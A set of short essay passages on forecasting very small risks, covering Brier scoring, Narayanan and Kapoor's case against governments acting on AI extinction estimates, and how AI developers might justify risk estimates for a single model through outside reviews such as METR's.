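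A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimate of a very small risk is accurate, because they can greatly overestimate such risks without the record showing it. If the right probability for each of 100 unlikely events is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, each estimate is a hundred times too high. Under the Brier rule, however, this adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty for each question, and a slight advantage on ordinary questions would more than make up for that.

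Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about governments, and they allow private decision-makers to act on whatever estimates they find convincing. One reply is that governments can't avoid the question either. A government that leaves AI alone because the probability is unknown has made the same choice as one that considers the probability small, and it may also need to defend that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still prefer policies that are worth having across a wide range of probabilities.

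The objections to estimating the probability of human extinction apply unevenly to a single AI model. The lack of a reference class is less serious, because a developer can compare the model with earlier ones and test it repeatedly, which nobody can do with human extinction. The objection about track records applies in full. Suppose a developer assigned a 0.1% probability to a harmful trait in each of 20 models and found the trait in none. If the right figure had been 1%, there would still have been an 82% chance of the same record, assuming the developer would have detected the trait in any model that had it.

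The exemption for private decision-makers is the hardest part to apply. An AI company is private, but a harmful release can affect people who never agreed to take the risk, and the company owes them a justification in much the same way a government would. A figure that only the company's own staff accept doesn't provide that justification. Outside reviews such as METR's come closer to providing it, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the automation risk. It didn't, and METR says nothing was redacted.
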